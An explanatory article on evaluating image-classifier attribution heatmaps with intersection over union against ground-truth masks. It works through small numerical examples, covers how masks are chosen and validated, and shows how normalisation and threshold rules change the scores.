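# Scoring attribution heatmaps against ground-truth masks with intersection over union, and what thresholding loses

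## Heatmaps, masks and intersection over union

An attribution map, or heatmap, is an array of numbers that estimate how much each pixel of an image contributed to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in an image and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. The output is usually the score of one class, such as "horse". People view the array as a coloured overlay, often with the strongest contributions in red. There is no agreed way to divide a score among pixels, so different explanation methods can give quite different maps for the same image and network.

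Some methods use gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) described a basic version, which computes how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly and treats a large rate of change as a large contribution. This takes one backward pass through the network, but the raw maps tend to be noisy. Integrated Gradients refines the method by summing the gradients along a straight path from a blank image to the real one. The mammography study *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) used between 64 and 512 steps along that path.

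Class-activation methods start further inside the network, from the coarse grids of intermediate values ("feature maps") that a convolutional network computes. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which adds these grids together using weights from the classifier and therefore works only on networks of one design. Grad-CAM avoids this restriction. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it into one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The result can be as coarse as 7 × 7 cells. Software then stretches it to the size of the picture, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs.

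Perturbation methods alter part of the image and record how the model's score changes. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* applies this to mammograms by blurring a 12.5 mm window, moving it in 6 mm steps and recording the drop in score at each position.

People make heatmaps largely to diagnose faults in a network. Suppose a network recognises horses by a watermark that one photographer left on the training pictures. Its test results may look excellent, but a heatmap that peaks on the watermark would reveal the problem. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a similar ideal, in which a developer compares the heatmap with what it ought to look like, traces the discrepancy to a faulty part of the algorithm, repairs it and tries again.

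That only works if the heatmap depends on what the network has learnt, and some heatmaps barely do. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) put random weights into the final, classifying part of a trained network, and the heatmaps from one class-activation method, Eigen-CAM, barely changed. Someone looking at a red patch on a horse can't see this. Researchers therefore score heatmaps numerically, and one of the most common scores measures how much a heatmap overlaps with a region someone marked in advance.

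### Scoring one heatmap by hand

The ground-truth mask is a binary map the size of the image, with a one at each pixel that a correct heatmap should highlight and a zero everywhere else. In many datasets the mask follows the outline of the object, which may not be the right target. G denotes the set of pixels with a one.

The mask holds ones and zeros while the heatmap holds graded values, so the usual procedure starts by binarising the heatmap. The evaluator picks a threshold τ, by one of several rules. Every pixel with attribution at or above τ becomes a one, and every other pixel becomes a zero. Write A_τ for the pixels that survive. Intersection over union (IoU) is then

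IoU = |A_τ ∩ G| / |A_τ ∪ G|

or in words, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have no pixel in common.

Here is a heatmap of sixteen pixels, with the four pixels of the mask in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | **0.9** | **0.7** | 0.1 |
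| Row 3 | 0.2 | **0.8** | **0.4** | 0.6 |
| Row 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

At τ = 0.5, five pixels pass the threshold: 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 inside the mask, and 0.6 and 0.5 outside it. The mask pixel with value 0.4 does not pass. The intersection has three pixels and the union has six (the five that pass plus the missed mask pixel), so IoU = 3/6 = 0.5.

Pixel precision is the fraction of surviving pixels that lie in the mask, here 3/5 = 0.6. Pixel recall is the fraction of the mask that survived, here 3/4 = 0.75. With names for the counts, three true positives (TP), two false positives (FP) and one false negative (FN), the three scores line up:

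precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

IoU, precision and recall have the same numerator, and IoU has the largest denominator, so it can never exceed the other two. A heatmap that highlights all sixteen pixels has perfect recall but an IoU of 4/16 = 0.25. One that highlights only its hottest pixel has perfect precision, but its IoU is also 0.25.

Many papers print the Dice score, which for binary maps is the same thing as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

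Dice = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The last denominator is the union plus TP. Dividing top and bottom by the union gives

Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)

On the grid this comes to 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which matches the harmonic mean of 0.6 and 0.75. The slope of the formula is 2/(1 + IoU)², which is always positive, so Dice rises whenever IoU rises. On a single image, the two scores therefore rank any set of binary maps in the same order, and reporting both adds no information.

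Averaged over several images, IoU and Dice can rank methods differently, because the formula that converts one to the other is nonlinear. Say one method gets an IoU of 0.5 on each of two images, and a rival gets 1.0 and 0.05. The rival wins on mean IoU (0.525 against 0.5) but loses on mean Dice (0.55 against 0.67). It is hard to say how often this happens with real heatmaps, but at least one large table contains no case of it. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) scored six attribution methods on six networks, and mean IoU and mean F1 rank the methods identically on every network. The conversion formula still fails on their averages, as expected. For their own method on ResNet101, a standard image network, the mean IoU of 0.162 would convert to an F1 of about 0.28, but the mean F1 they report is 0.242.

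### From object contests to heatmaps

Grove Karl Gilbert introduced intersection over union in 1884 as a "ratio of verification" for checking predictions. Paul Jaccard later arrived at it independently, so it is also called the Jaccard index. It became familiar in image work through the Pascal VOC challenge, an annual contest in which programs had to find twenty kinds of object in photographs from Flickr.

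Everingham, Eslami and colleagues describe two uses of IoU in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*. In the detection task, a program drew a box around each object, and a box counted as correct only if its IoU with the annotators' box exceeded 0.5. Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an IoU of exactly 0.5. In the segmentation task, a program assigned a class to every pixel, and the organisers scored each class by its IoU, excluding a strip along object borders that the annotators had marked as void.

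The contest had good reasons for choosing IoU. Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin review the alternatives in *What is a good evaluation measure for semantic segmentation?* Overall pixel accuracy, the share of pixels with the right label, is a poor guide when most of the image is background, and background covers 70 to 75% of all pixels in the VOC data. In the small grid above, a map that highlights nothing gets twelve of the sixteen pixels right, an accuracy of 75%, but has an IoU of zero. Accuracy averaged over classes has the opposite problem. It amounts to recall, so a program can raise it by never predicting background, which lowers the score for only one class in the average. IoU falls with both false alarms and misses, and VOC has used it for segmentation since 2008.

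Csurka and colleagues criticized IoU because it counts pixels and is a weak measure of how well a segment follows the object's contour. They also objected to pooling the pixels of a whole dataset before dividing, since large objects then dominate. If one image has an intersection of 900 pixels and a union of 1,000, and another has 10 and 100, the pooled IoU is 0.83, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 0.5. The label "mIoU" in a results table can mean an average over classes or an average over images.

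Everingham and colleagues note that segmentation entries in the contest carried no confidence values. Each entry was a set of labels, as was the ground truth, and IoU is suited to comparing the two. A heatmap consists only of graded values, so someone has to discard the grades before applying IoU.

Intersection over union came to be applied to heatmaps through object localisation, where it is a reasonable measure because the heatmap is used to find the object. Outlining objects by hand is slow (easily ten times as slow as drawing boxes, by the VOC organisers' estimate), so a classifier that could locate objects after training only on image-level labels would be useful. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* proposed using gradient maps for this in 2013. Two years later, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* tested class activation maps on the ImageNet contest's localisation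 benchmark, with no boxes in training.

Later authors used the same score to judge whether a heatmap is a good explanation. Tjoa and Guan cite a synthetic flower dataset with masks over the features that distinguish one class from another. Its makers thresholded heatmaps and computed IoU against those masks. This question is harder to settle by overlap than the original one, because if a network relies on what surrounds an object, an accurate heatmap will overlap badly with the object's outline. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accept this limitation and treat annotations as a proxy for the evidence a model used.

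### Who still reports it, and beside what

Papers still routinely report IoU in their results tables. Besides the two 2026 papers already mentioned, *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) applies it to the attention maps of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and weigh them against one another. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to heatmaps from models that handle both pictures and text. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) apply it to video, where frames replace pixels and the mask is the span of time during which a step of a procedure occurs.

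| Paper | Ground truth | Scores beside IoU |
|---|---|---|
| *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* | Object masks (ImageNet-Segmentation, Pascal VOC) | Pixel accuracy, mean average precision |
| Myana and colleagues | Object masks (ImageNet-S) | Pixel accuracy, pixel F1 |
| Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues | Object boxes (Pascal VOC), tumour masks (brain MRI) | Pointing game, energy pointing game, lift, deletion and insertion |
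| *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* | Object masks (ImageNet-S50) | Energy pointing game |
| Trędowicz and colleagues | Annotated time intervals (instructional videos) | Peak inside the interval, attribution share inside the interval |

The pointing game checks only whether the heatmap's highest pixel lies inside the ground-truth region. The energy pointing game measures the share of all attribution that falls inside that region. Lift divides this share by the fraction of the image the region covers, so a uniform map scores 1. Deletion and insertion remove or restore pixels in order of attribution and track the class score, so they need no mask.

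Pixel accuracy is the least useful metric to report alongside IoU, because of the problem the VOC contest ran into. In the ResNet101 results of Myana and colleagues, their method has more than seven times the IoU of an older gradient method called IDGI (0.162 against 0.021), but the pixel accuracies are 65.8% and 63.2%. F1 ranks the methods in the same order as IoU, as expected from the algebra.

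Scores that keep the heatmap's graded values can give more information than IoU, though sometimes the two agree. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* reports that energy pointing and mIoU follow the same trend throughout. Some authors don't use IoU. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) measures localisation mainly by energy pointing, with the plain pointing game as a looser check.

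But lift and IoU can also disagree, most clearly in the results of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues. On Pascal VOC, their new heatmap has a median lift of 1.71, the highest of any method they compared, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, has 1.40. With the threshold at half the heatmap's maximum, however, their map has a mean IoU of 26.1%, against 42.8% for Grad-CAM++. They attribute this to the size of the boxes, which cover 44% of the image on average, because at a fixed threshold a diffuse map fills a large box better than a concentrated one does. If they are right, the ranking should change for small objects. On objects that cover less than a tenth of the image, their map does have the highest IoU of all the methods, 33.3% against 31.2% for the runner-up.

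## Choosing the ground-truth mask

Researchers call a heatmap faithful if it shows what the model used, whether or not people would expect it. A high IoU is evidence of faithfulness only if the mask marks the pixels the model used. Most masks are outlines or boxes that people drew around an object without knowing anything about the model. The alternative is to build images in which only certain pixels indicate the label, and to use those pixels as the mask. This takes more work but gives better grounds for treating the mask as correct.

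### Masks that outline the object

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier, trained on the Pascal VOC photographs, that relied on a copyright watermark to recognise horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried one, and the people who assembled the benchmark had not noticed. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the classifier also recognised boats by the water and trains by the rails.

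Suppose the horse fills the four masked pixels of the earlier grid, and the watermark fills the two leftmost pixels of the bottom row. A faithful heatmap highlights the two watermark pixels and gets an IoU of 0/6 = 0. A heatmap that highlights exactly the horse gets 1, and a developer who trusted it would release a classifier that detects the watermark instead of the horse.

Few models are that bad, but ordinary classifiers do use context. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that networks could reach non-trivial accuracy on ImageNet from backgrounds alone, although more accurate networks depended on them less. This is still true of recent models. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and tested six networks on the results. The networks identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1%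 for guessing among a thousand classes. Placing the objects on plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points. So the object supplies most of the evidence in a typical ImageNet photograph, and an object mask is still useful even though it leaves some evidence out.

Datasets differ a lot in how well the background alone predicts the class. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested networks on mostly background patches from eight agricultural datasets. On OpenSprayer, accuracy was 70.2% on the patches and 93.4% on whole images. On PlantDoc and Oxford-102, accuracy on the patches was no better than chance, so an object mask is much easier to justify for those two datasets than for OpenSprayer.

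Medical masks have the same problem. In the brain-scan results of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, glioma and meningioma tumours take up similar areas (3.9% and 4.7% of the image), but the median heatmap lift is 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. They suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by swelling and displaced tissue outside the tumour's outline. If so, the low glioma score reflects what the classifier uses rather than an error in the heatmap.

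A heatmap with little connection to the model can also score well. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that always choosing the centre of the image does well at the pointing game. On the brain scans, the IoU of LayerCAM (14.7%) is not statistically distinguishable from that of the new method of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues (15.4%), although LayerCAM's maps are largely insensitive to the classifier's weights. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that most of the class-specific heatmaps they compared on breast MRI landed on the lesion in malignant cases, but the methods' scores on the deletion test differed substantially. They note that a heatmap may land on a lesion simply because of the structure of the image.

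Heatmaps drawn from a network's last layers can also highlight background when the evidence came from the object, if they treat each cell of the final grid as standing for the patch of image beneath it. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) read a class prediction from each of these cells in five ImageNet networks. With the object hidden, at least one background cell still predicted the right class in 25 to 38% of images, which is more evidence that the networks use context. With the object visible, the figure for the two transformers was about 90%. Most of that presumably came from the object, because attention moves information between positions.

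### Ducks, feet and water

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proved that an object mask can be out of reach even for an ideal heatmap. They divide a photograph into patches and suppose that each patch shows one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. Each patch gets as its score the true probability that the photograph has the label "duck", given that cue. Nobody could learn a better score from image labels alone. The lemma says that a threshold separating object patches from background patches exists if and only if

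p(duck | object cue) / p(duck | background cue) ≥ 1

for every pairing of an object cue with a background cue, leaving aside pairings of probability zero.

The proof is short. If every object cue scores at least as high as every background cue, the threshold can go between the lowest object score and the highest background score. Conversely, if some threshold separates the two groups, every object cue lies at or above it and every background cue at or below it, so no ratio can be less than 1. (Choe and colleagues assume continuous scores, so that ties don't matter.)

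Photographs of ducks can break the condition because they show a lot of water and few feet. The following example uses invented counts.

| Cue | Patches in duck photos | Patches in other photos | p(duck given the cue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Water | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Feet | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

The ratio for feet and water is 0.50/0.75, or about 0.67, so no threshold keeps the head and feet without the water. A threshold of 0.5 keeps everything and gives an IoU of 1,000/4,000 = 0.25 over the duck photographs. A threshold of 0.6 keeps the head and water but drops the feet, which gives an IoU of 900/4,000, or about 0.23. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only the head and gives an IoU of 900/1,000 = 0.9.

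The lemma only rules out a perfect separation, and an IoU of 0.9 is still good. The best possible IoU depends on how much of the object consists of weak cues. If plain brown plumage were as uninformative as the feet, and the two together made up 600 of the duck's 1,000 patches, the best IoU would be 0.4.

Bayes' rule shows where the ratio comes from:

p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] ÷ [p(feet) / p(water)]

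It leads Choe and colleagues to suggest either collecting duck photographs with more visible feet or adding photographs of water without ducks. Adding 5,000 duckless water patches to the table lowers p(duck | water) to 3,000/9,000, or 0.33. The ratio rises to 1.5, and a threshold of 0.5 now recovers the head and feet exactly. The duck photographs and their masks haven't changed, so whether a faithful heatmap can match the outline depends here on the rest of the training data.

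### Covering the whole object

Even a model that ignores context may use only parts of the object, but a heatmap has to cover the object's whole surface to get a high IoU. Arras and colleagues object to IoU for this reason. If the model uses a set of pixels U inside the mask G, a heatmap that marks exactly U has an IoU of |U|/|G|.

That ceiling can be low. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) searched for small sets of pixels that are enough for a network to keep its original top class when all other pixels are set to a fixed blank value. On ImageNet photographs, these sets averaged 5.4% of the image for a large transformer, EVA Giant, and 25% for an older network, Inception-ResNet V2. Suppose the object contains these pixels and covers 44% of the image, as the VOC boxes do on average. A heatmap that marked exactly these pixels would have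 an IoU of 0.12 for EVA Giant and 0.57 for Inception-ResNet, so EVA Giant would seem to have a much worse explanation even though it is the more accurate classifier.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. A network that needs only 5% of an image may still use more when it is given the whole image, and one image often contains several sufficient sets of pixels. But the sets differ between models. For one photograph of a seashell, the set for a ResNet-152 had no pixels in common with the set for another network, so no single mask can mark what both of them used.

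None of this matters to someone who wants to use heatmaps to find objects, since covering the object is then the goal.

### Images with a known answer

Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, objected early on that object-based scoring ignores context. They instead used the synthetic flower dataset mentioned earlier, whose classes differ only in the colour of one part, or in both the colour and which part has it. The mask covers that part. Tjoa and Guan went further with drawings of cells, marking the cell's location and its distinguishing features, such as a bar across the middle, as separate regions.

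These masks record which features the designer expected a network to use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) aims to guarantee that the network uses the features in the mask. Its method starts with real photographs of two bird species and has two steps.

The first step is to scramble the labels. Each photograph keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other one. A classifier that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the bird in the photograph doesn't help predict them.

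The second step alters part of each photograph according to its new label. For example, it might stamp a watermark on the photographs with the new label "positive" and leave the rest unchanged. The pixels that a manipulation can change are its effective region. The union of these regions over all the manipulations in the dataset is the joint effective region, which is used as the mask.

If a model trained on the altered photographs reaches 95% accuracy at r = 0.5, it must have used information from the joint effective region. With 200 test photographs, the chance of guessing at least 95% of coin-toss labels correctly is below 10⁻⁴³.

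The mask has to be the union of the regions where any class's feature can appear, because a missing feature can also be evidence. Zhou and colleagues imagine photographs with a watermark along the top edge for one class and along the bottom edge for the other. A model could use only the top edge and predict the second class whenever there is no watermark there. A faithful heatmap for the second class would highlight the empty top edge, which would be scored as an error if the mask covered only the bottom watermark.

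Zhou and colleagues found that two earlier datasets assumed which part of the image a model would rely on without establishing it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues had paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so these results didn't show which one it relied on. A 2019 benchmark by Yang and Kim expected high attribution on a foreground object that matched the label, although the background was sufficient to predict the label. Both datasets also involved cutting out objects, which can leave evidence of the label in the background, such as a dog-shaped hole.

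For the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, each on two similar species and one of five manipulations: blurred margins, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of noisy pixels or a watermark. For the 70% of networks that passed 95% accuracy, they measured the share of each heatmap's attribution that fell inside the joint effective region, instead of IoU. This share should be close to 100% whatever the size of the region.

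None of the five heatmap methods did this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. On average, SHAP put 69% of its attribution in a region that covered 40% of the image, a lift of about 1.7 out of a possible 2.5. The other 31% went to pixels unrelated to the label.

Further tests were no more encouraging:

- All the methods tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a model gave a negative answer.
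- As a network's accuracy rose during training, the share inside the region should have risen as well. It did so clearly only for SHAP with watermarks.
- Making the manipulation more visible raised the share only for SHAP with watermarks. The faint artefacts that people most need help to find were therefore no easier for any method, and harder for SHAP.

They also varied r, which lets the original photograph regain some value. A Shapley value for two contributors averages what one adds alone and what it adds to the other. For a perfect classifier, the altered region alone raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The original content alone allows an accuracy of at most r, so adding the region to it gains at least 1 − r. The average of these gains is at least (1.5 − r)/2. The total credit is 0.5, so the region's share should be at least 1.5 − r, or 80% at r = 0.7. Many of the heatmaps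 fell outside the permitted range, including some from SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values.

This is the strongest evidence here against the heatmap methods themselves, because the networks did depend on the marked region. But the mask would still be a poor one for IoU. The watermark appears at a random position within a rectangle, and the joint effective region includes the whole rectangle. If the text fills a tenth of the rectangle, a heatmap that highlights only the text has a perfect share but an IoU of 0.1.

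Although the model is guaranteed to use the region, it may also use other pixels to interpret it. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) calls such pixels "suppressor variables" and gives the example of background that captures the lighting in a photograph. Suppose an object pixel equals signal plus lighting, and a background pixel equals lighting alone. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the background pixel from the object pixel, even though the background pixel contains no information about the label. If the mask includes only the object pixel, a faithful heatmap that marks both has an IoU of 0.5. The darkened centre in the bird photographs may be another example, since comparing the centre with the margins is a sensible way to detect darkening.

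*XAI-TRIS* treats attribution to suppressors as an error and measures this error on images it builds from small block shapes and smoothed noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same images, with the shape as the mask. This mask is reasonable for testing whether a heatmap finds the pixels that carry information about the label, but testing whether it finds the pixels the model used requires a different mask.

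### Checking a mask before using it

Before scoring heatmaps against a mask, an evaluator can test the mask by removing its pixels and checking whether the model's prediction changes. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a minimal set of pixels necessary if hiding it changes the model's top class, and sufficient if the model returns that class from the set alone. Human annotations often fail the test of necessity. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), filling in the regions that people had marked changed the network's prediction in only 21% of cases, and blurring them changed it in 10%. The marked regions did matter, since deleting random regions of the same area had much smaller effects.

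The gap between 21% and 10% also shows that the result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Poolpol and colleagues scored deletion by the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. When they replaced patches with black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random order scored 0.355. When they instead blocked the network's attention to the patches, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. Trying more than one replacement is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a model does or doesn't need a region.

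A prediction can also stay the same when either the object or the background is removed, because each is enough evidence on its own. The evaluator should therefore test whether a model can succeed using only the pixels outside the mask. *ICONIC-444* (2026) does this for photographs of almonds by making three versions of the data: the originals, one with the background removed and one with the almonds removed. It trains a network on each version and tests it on all three. Networks trained on the originals or on the almonds alone did well on both of those versions but reached only about 14% with the almonds removed. The network trained on backgrounds did poorly on all three versions.

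Training the extra network is worthwhile because a model that fails on pictures without objects may fail only because the input is unfamiliar. A network trained on such pictures doesn't have that problem, so its failure is better evidence that they contain no clue. If it succeeds, a clue exists, but the original model may not use it. The removal must also leave no outline, or the network will learn the shape of the hole.

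The last thing to check is whether the absence of a feature could be evidence. In the cell drawings of Tjoa and Guan, one class is a plain round cell and another is the same cell with a bar across it. For the plain cell, their mask marks the border as the distinguishing feature. But the barred cell has a border too, and a network could tell the two apart by the empty middle. Where classes differ by a missing feature, the mask should include the place where that feature would have been.

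## Turning the heatmap into a binary map

The small grid in the earlier sections had one non-negative number per pixel, at the same resolution as the mask. Few explanation methods produce that directly, so before choosing a threshold, an evaluator usually has to merge colour channels, deal with negative values, match the resolutions of the heatmap and mask, and put the values on a common scale. Papers tend to cover these steps in a line or two, but any of them can change the score.

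### Before the threshold

A gradient method returns three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to merge them, so they tried ten ways, including the sum, the largest absolute value and the sum of squares. The choice can change which of two pixels ranks higher. Suppose one pixel has attributions of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1, and another has 0.3 in every channel. The second pixel has the larger sum (0.9 against 0.2), but the first has the larger absolute value (0.6 against 0.3). In their tests, the largest absolute value worked best for scores based on ranking, and sums of squares worked best for scores based on the share of attribution. They reported each explanation method under whichever rule gave it the highest score, which favors every method but means they used the masks to help choose the rule.

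A negative attribution normally means that the pixel counted against the class. Evaluators set negative values to zero, take absolute values or square all the values. Setting negatives to zero suits a mask that marks evidence for the class, and Grad-CAM already does this. Absolute values make more sense for plain gradients, whose sign shows only whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. A black cat on a white sofa could have negative gradients all over its fur, even if the network identifies the cat by its fur.

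Squaring also removes the sign, but it stretches the scale. On the grid, a threshold at half the maximum (0.45) keeps five pixels and gives an IoU of 0.5. After squaring, the maximum is 0.81 and half of it is 0.405, so only the pixels with original values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 pass. The IoU rises to 0.75, even though the pixels' ranking is unchanged.

Smoothing is common because gradient maps are speckled, while objects are solid. Wang and Farrahi (2023), in *Cascade Learning Localises Discriminant Features in Visual Scene Classification*, used a Gaussian filter, which fills the gaps but also spreads attribution past the object's edge. The result also depends on whether the map is scaled before or after it is blurred. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) scales each map to run from 0 to 1 and then blurs it. If a map has a single pixel at 1 and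 zeros elsewhere, averaging over 3 × 3 windows leaves nine pixels at 0.11, all below a threshold of 0.2. Scaling after the blur instead raises all nine to 1, so they all pass. Searching over thresholds, as the 2019 paper does, can partly compensate for this, but a fixed threshold can't.

Class-activation maps are coarser than the image, so they need stretching to match it. When a 7 × 7 grid covers an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. If the software copies each cell's value to all its pixels, the smallest region the map can highlight is 1,024 pixels, and an object of 16 × 16 pixels inside that region gets an IoU of 0.25 at best. Bilinear interpolation, which Arras and colleagues used for Grad-CAM, blends neighbouring cells, so the size of the highlighted patch depends on the threshold. A cell with value 1 surrounded by zeros becomes a patch with an area of about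 1.9 cells at a threshold of 0.2, and about 0.6 cells at 0.5. The evaluator can also shrink the mask. Arras and colleagues did this to match their network's input of 128 × 128 pixels, but shrinking a mask to 7 × 7 would erase small objects.

### Normalising, and what one pixel can do

Raw attributions differ so much between images that a single cutoff rarely works for all of them. Evaluators therefore rescale each map, usually in one of two ways:

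max normalisation: v′ = v / max

min-max normalisation: v′ = (v − min) / (max − min)

Both formulas fail on a map of zeros, which Grad-CAM sometimes produces. Arras and colleagues discarded those cases. Counting them as failures would lower Grad-CAM's score and arguably be fairer.

Both formulas also depend on extreme values. The table below shows how the grid changes when its top right pixel, which is outside the mask and started at 0, becomes an outlier.

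| Original value | No outlier | Outlier of −1, max | Outlier of −1, min-max | Outlier of 4.5, either formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| **IoU at a threshold of 0.5** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

A low outlier lifts the whole background over the threshold under min-max normalisation but does no harm under max normalisation. A high outlier pushes every other pixel below the threshold under both.

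Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, found that low outliers are fairly common in class activation maps. The outliers appear as black spots, and min-max normalisation brightens the rest of the map so much that the highlighted region fills most of the image. Ordinary negative values also have some effect. In a map that runs from −0.1 to 0.4, min-max normalisation turns an attribution of zero into 0.2, which is enough to pass one of the most popular thresholds.

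Their remedy is to subtract a low percentile of the map instead of its minimum. They tested it on a benchmark of bird photographs, measuring how often a box drawn from the heatmap matched the annotated one. With min-max normalisation, plain CAM scored 61.1% and Hide-and-Seek, a variant trained on images with missing patches, scored 60.6%. The new normalisation reversed their order, with CAM at 64.3% and Hide-and-Seek at 67.9%. ImageNet scores rose by only one or two points, and on a third dataset plain max normalisation did slightly better for both methods. An earlier proposal handles high outliers by dividing by the 90th percentile instead of the maximum, but on the birds it did worse than min-max for both methods.

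Normalisation affects these scores, even though they use the best threshold for each method, because the same threshold has to be used for the whole dataset. It wouldn't matter for a single image, because rescaling keeps the pixels in order and the same binary maps remain available. But a normalisation that shifts some images more than others makes it harder to find one threshold that suits them all.

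### Threshold rules

Applied to the original grid, the common rules give IoUs from 0.44 to 0.75.

| Rule | Pixels kept | IoU | What it takes from the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.2 of the maximum | 9 | 0.44 | Nothing |
| At least 0.5 of the maximum | 5 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| Above the median | 7 | 0.57 | Nothing |
| Top 25% of pixels | 4 | 0.60 | Nothing |
| Top K, with K the size of the mask | 4 | 0.60 | Its size |
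| Fewest pixels holding 75% of the attribution | 6 | 0.67 | Nothing |
| Best threshold in hindsight | 3 | 0.75 | All of it |

One option is to set the threshold at **a fixed fraction of the heatmap's maximum**. The original CAM work used 0.2. CutMix, a later training method that pastes patches of one image into another, used 0.15. According to a survey by Choe and colleagues, the CutMix paper describes max normalisation but its code uses min-max, so the 0.15 is ambiguous. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used 0.5 to compute IoU on RIVAL10, their set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs with object outlines. This rule assumes nothing about how large the evidence is, but it does assume that the peak is a sensible reference for the other values, which fails when the peak is an outlier. Choe and colleagues also say that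 the best fraction depends on the data and the network, so any fixed value favours some methods.

In *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Milani, Nikho and colleagues (2025) kept the pixels above the median of each Grad-CAM map, which is about half the image unless many values are equal. They were comparing heatmaps with a reference heatmap to detect networks trained on the wrong kind of X-ray, and maps of equal size are reasonable for that. Two unrelated halves of an image have an IoU of about 1/3. The mismatched networks averaged 0.32, and the suitable ones 0.46. The median is a poor threshold for comparison with a mask, because if the object covers 10% of the image, even a heatmap that ranks every object pixel above the background gets an IoU of only 0.2.

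Wang and Farrahi used a fixed percentile so that every binary map would cover the same number of pixels, which stops a method from gaining by highlighting more. In their 2026 video paper, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 25% of frames. The annotated steps fill half the frames on average, and the best possible IoU for such a clip is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Their method's IoU of 0.24 therefore looks better than it would if the maximum were 1, though random frame scores already reach an IoU of 0.17 to 0.18.

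In *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju kept the highest-scoring pixels in each heatmap, as many as the ground-truth mask contained. In one test they hid a faint patch of noise in chest X-rays so that it determined the label. Their own method, which also retrains the network, had an IoU of 0.82 with the patch, and Grad-CAM had 0.00. Under this rule a perfect ranking always gets an IoU of 1, whereas a percentile threshold can limit the maximum. But the rule assumes that the model used exactly as many pixels as the mask contains. It also relies on knowing the mask's size, which is reasonable for comparing explanation methods but isn't possible for someone looking for objects in new photographs.

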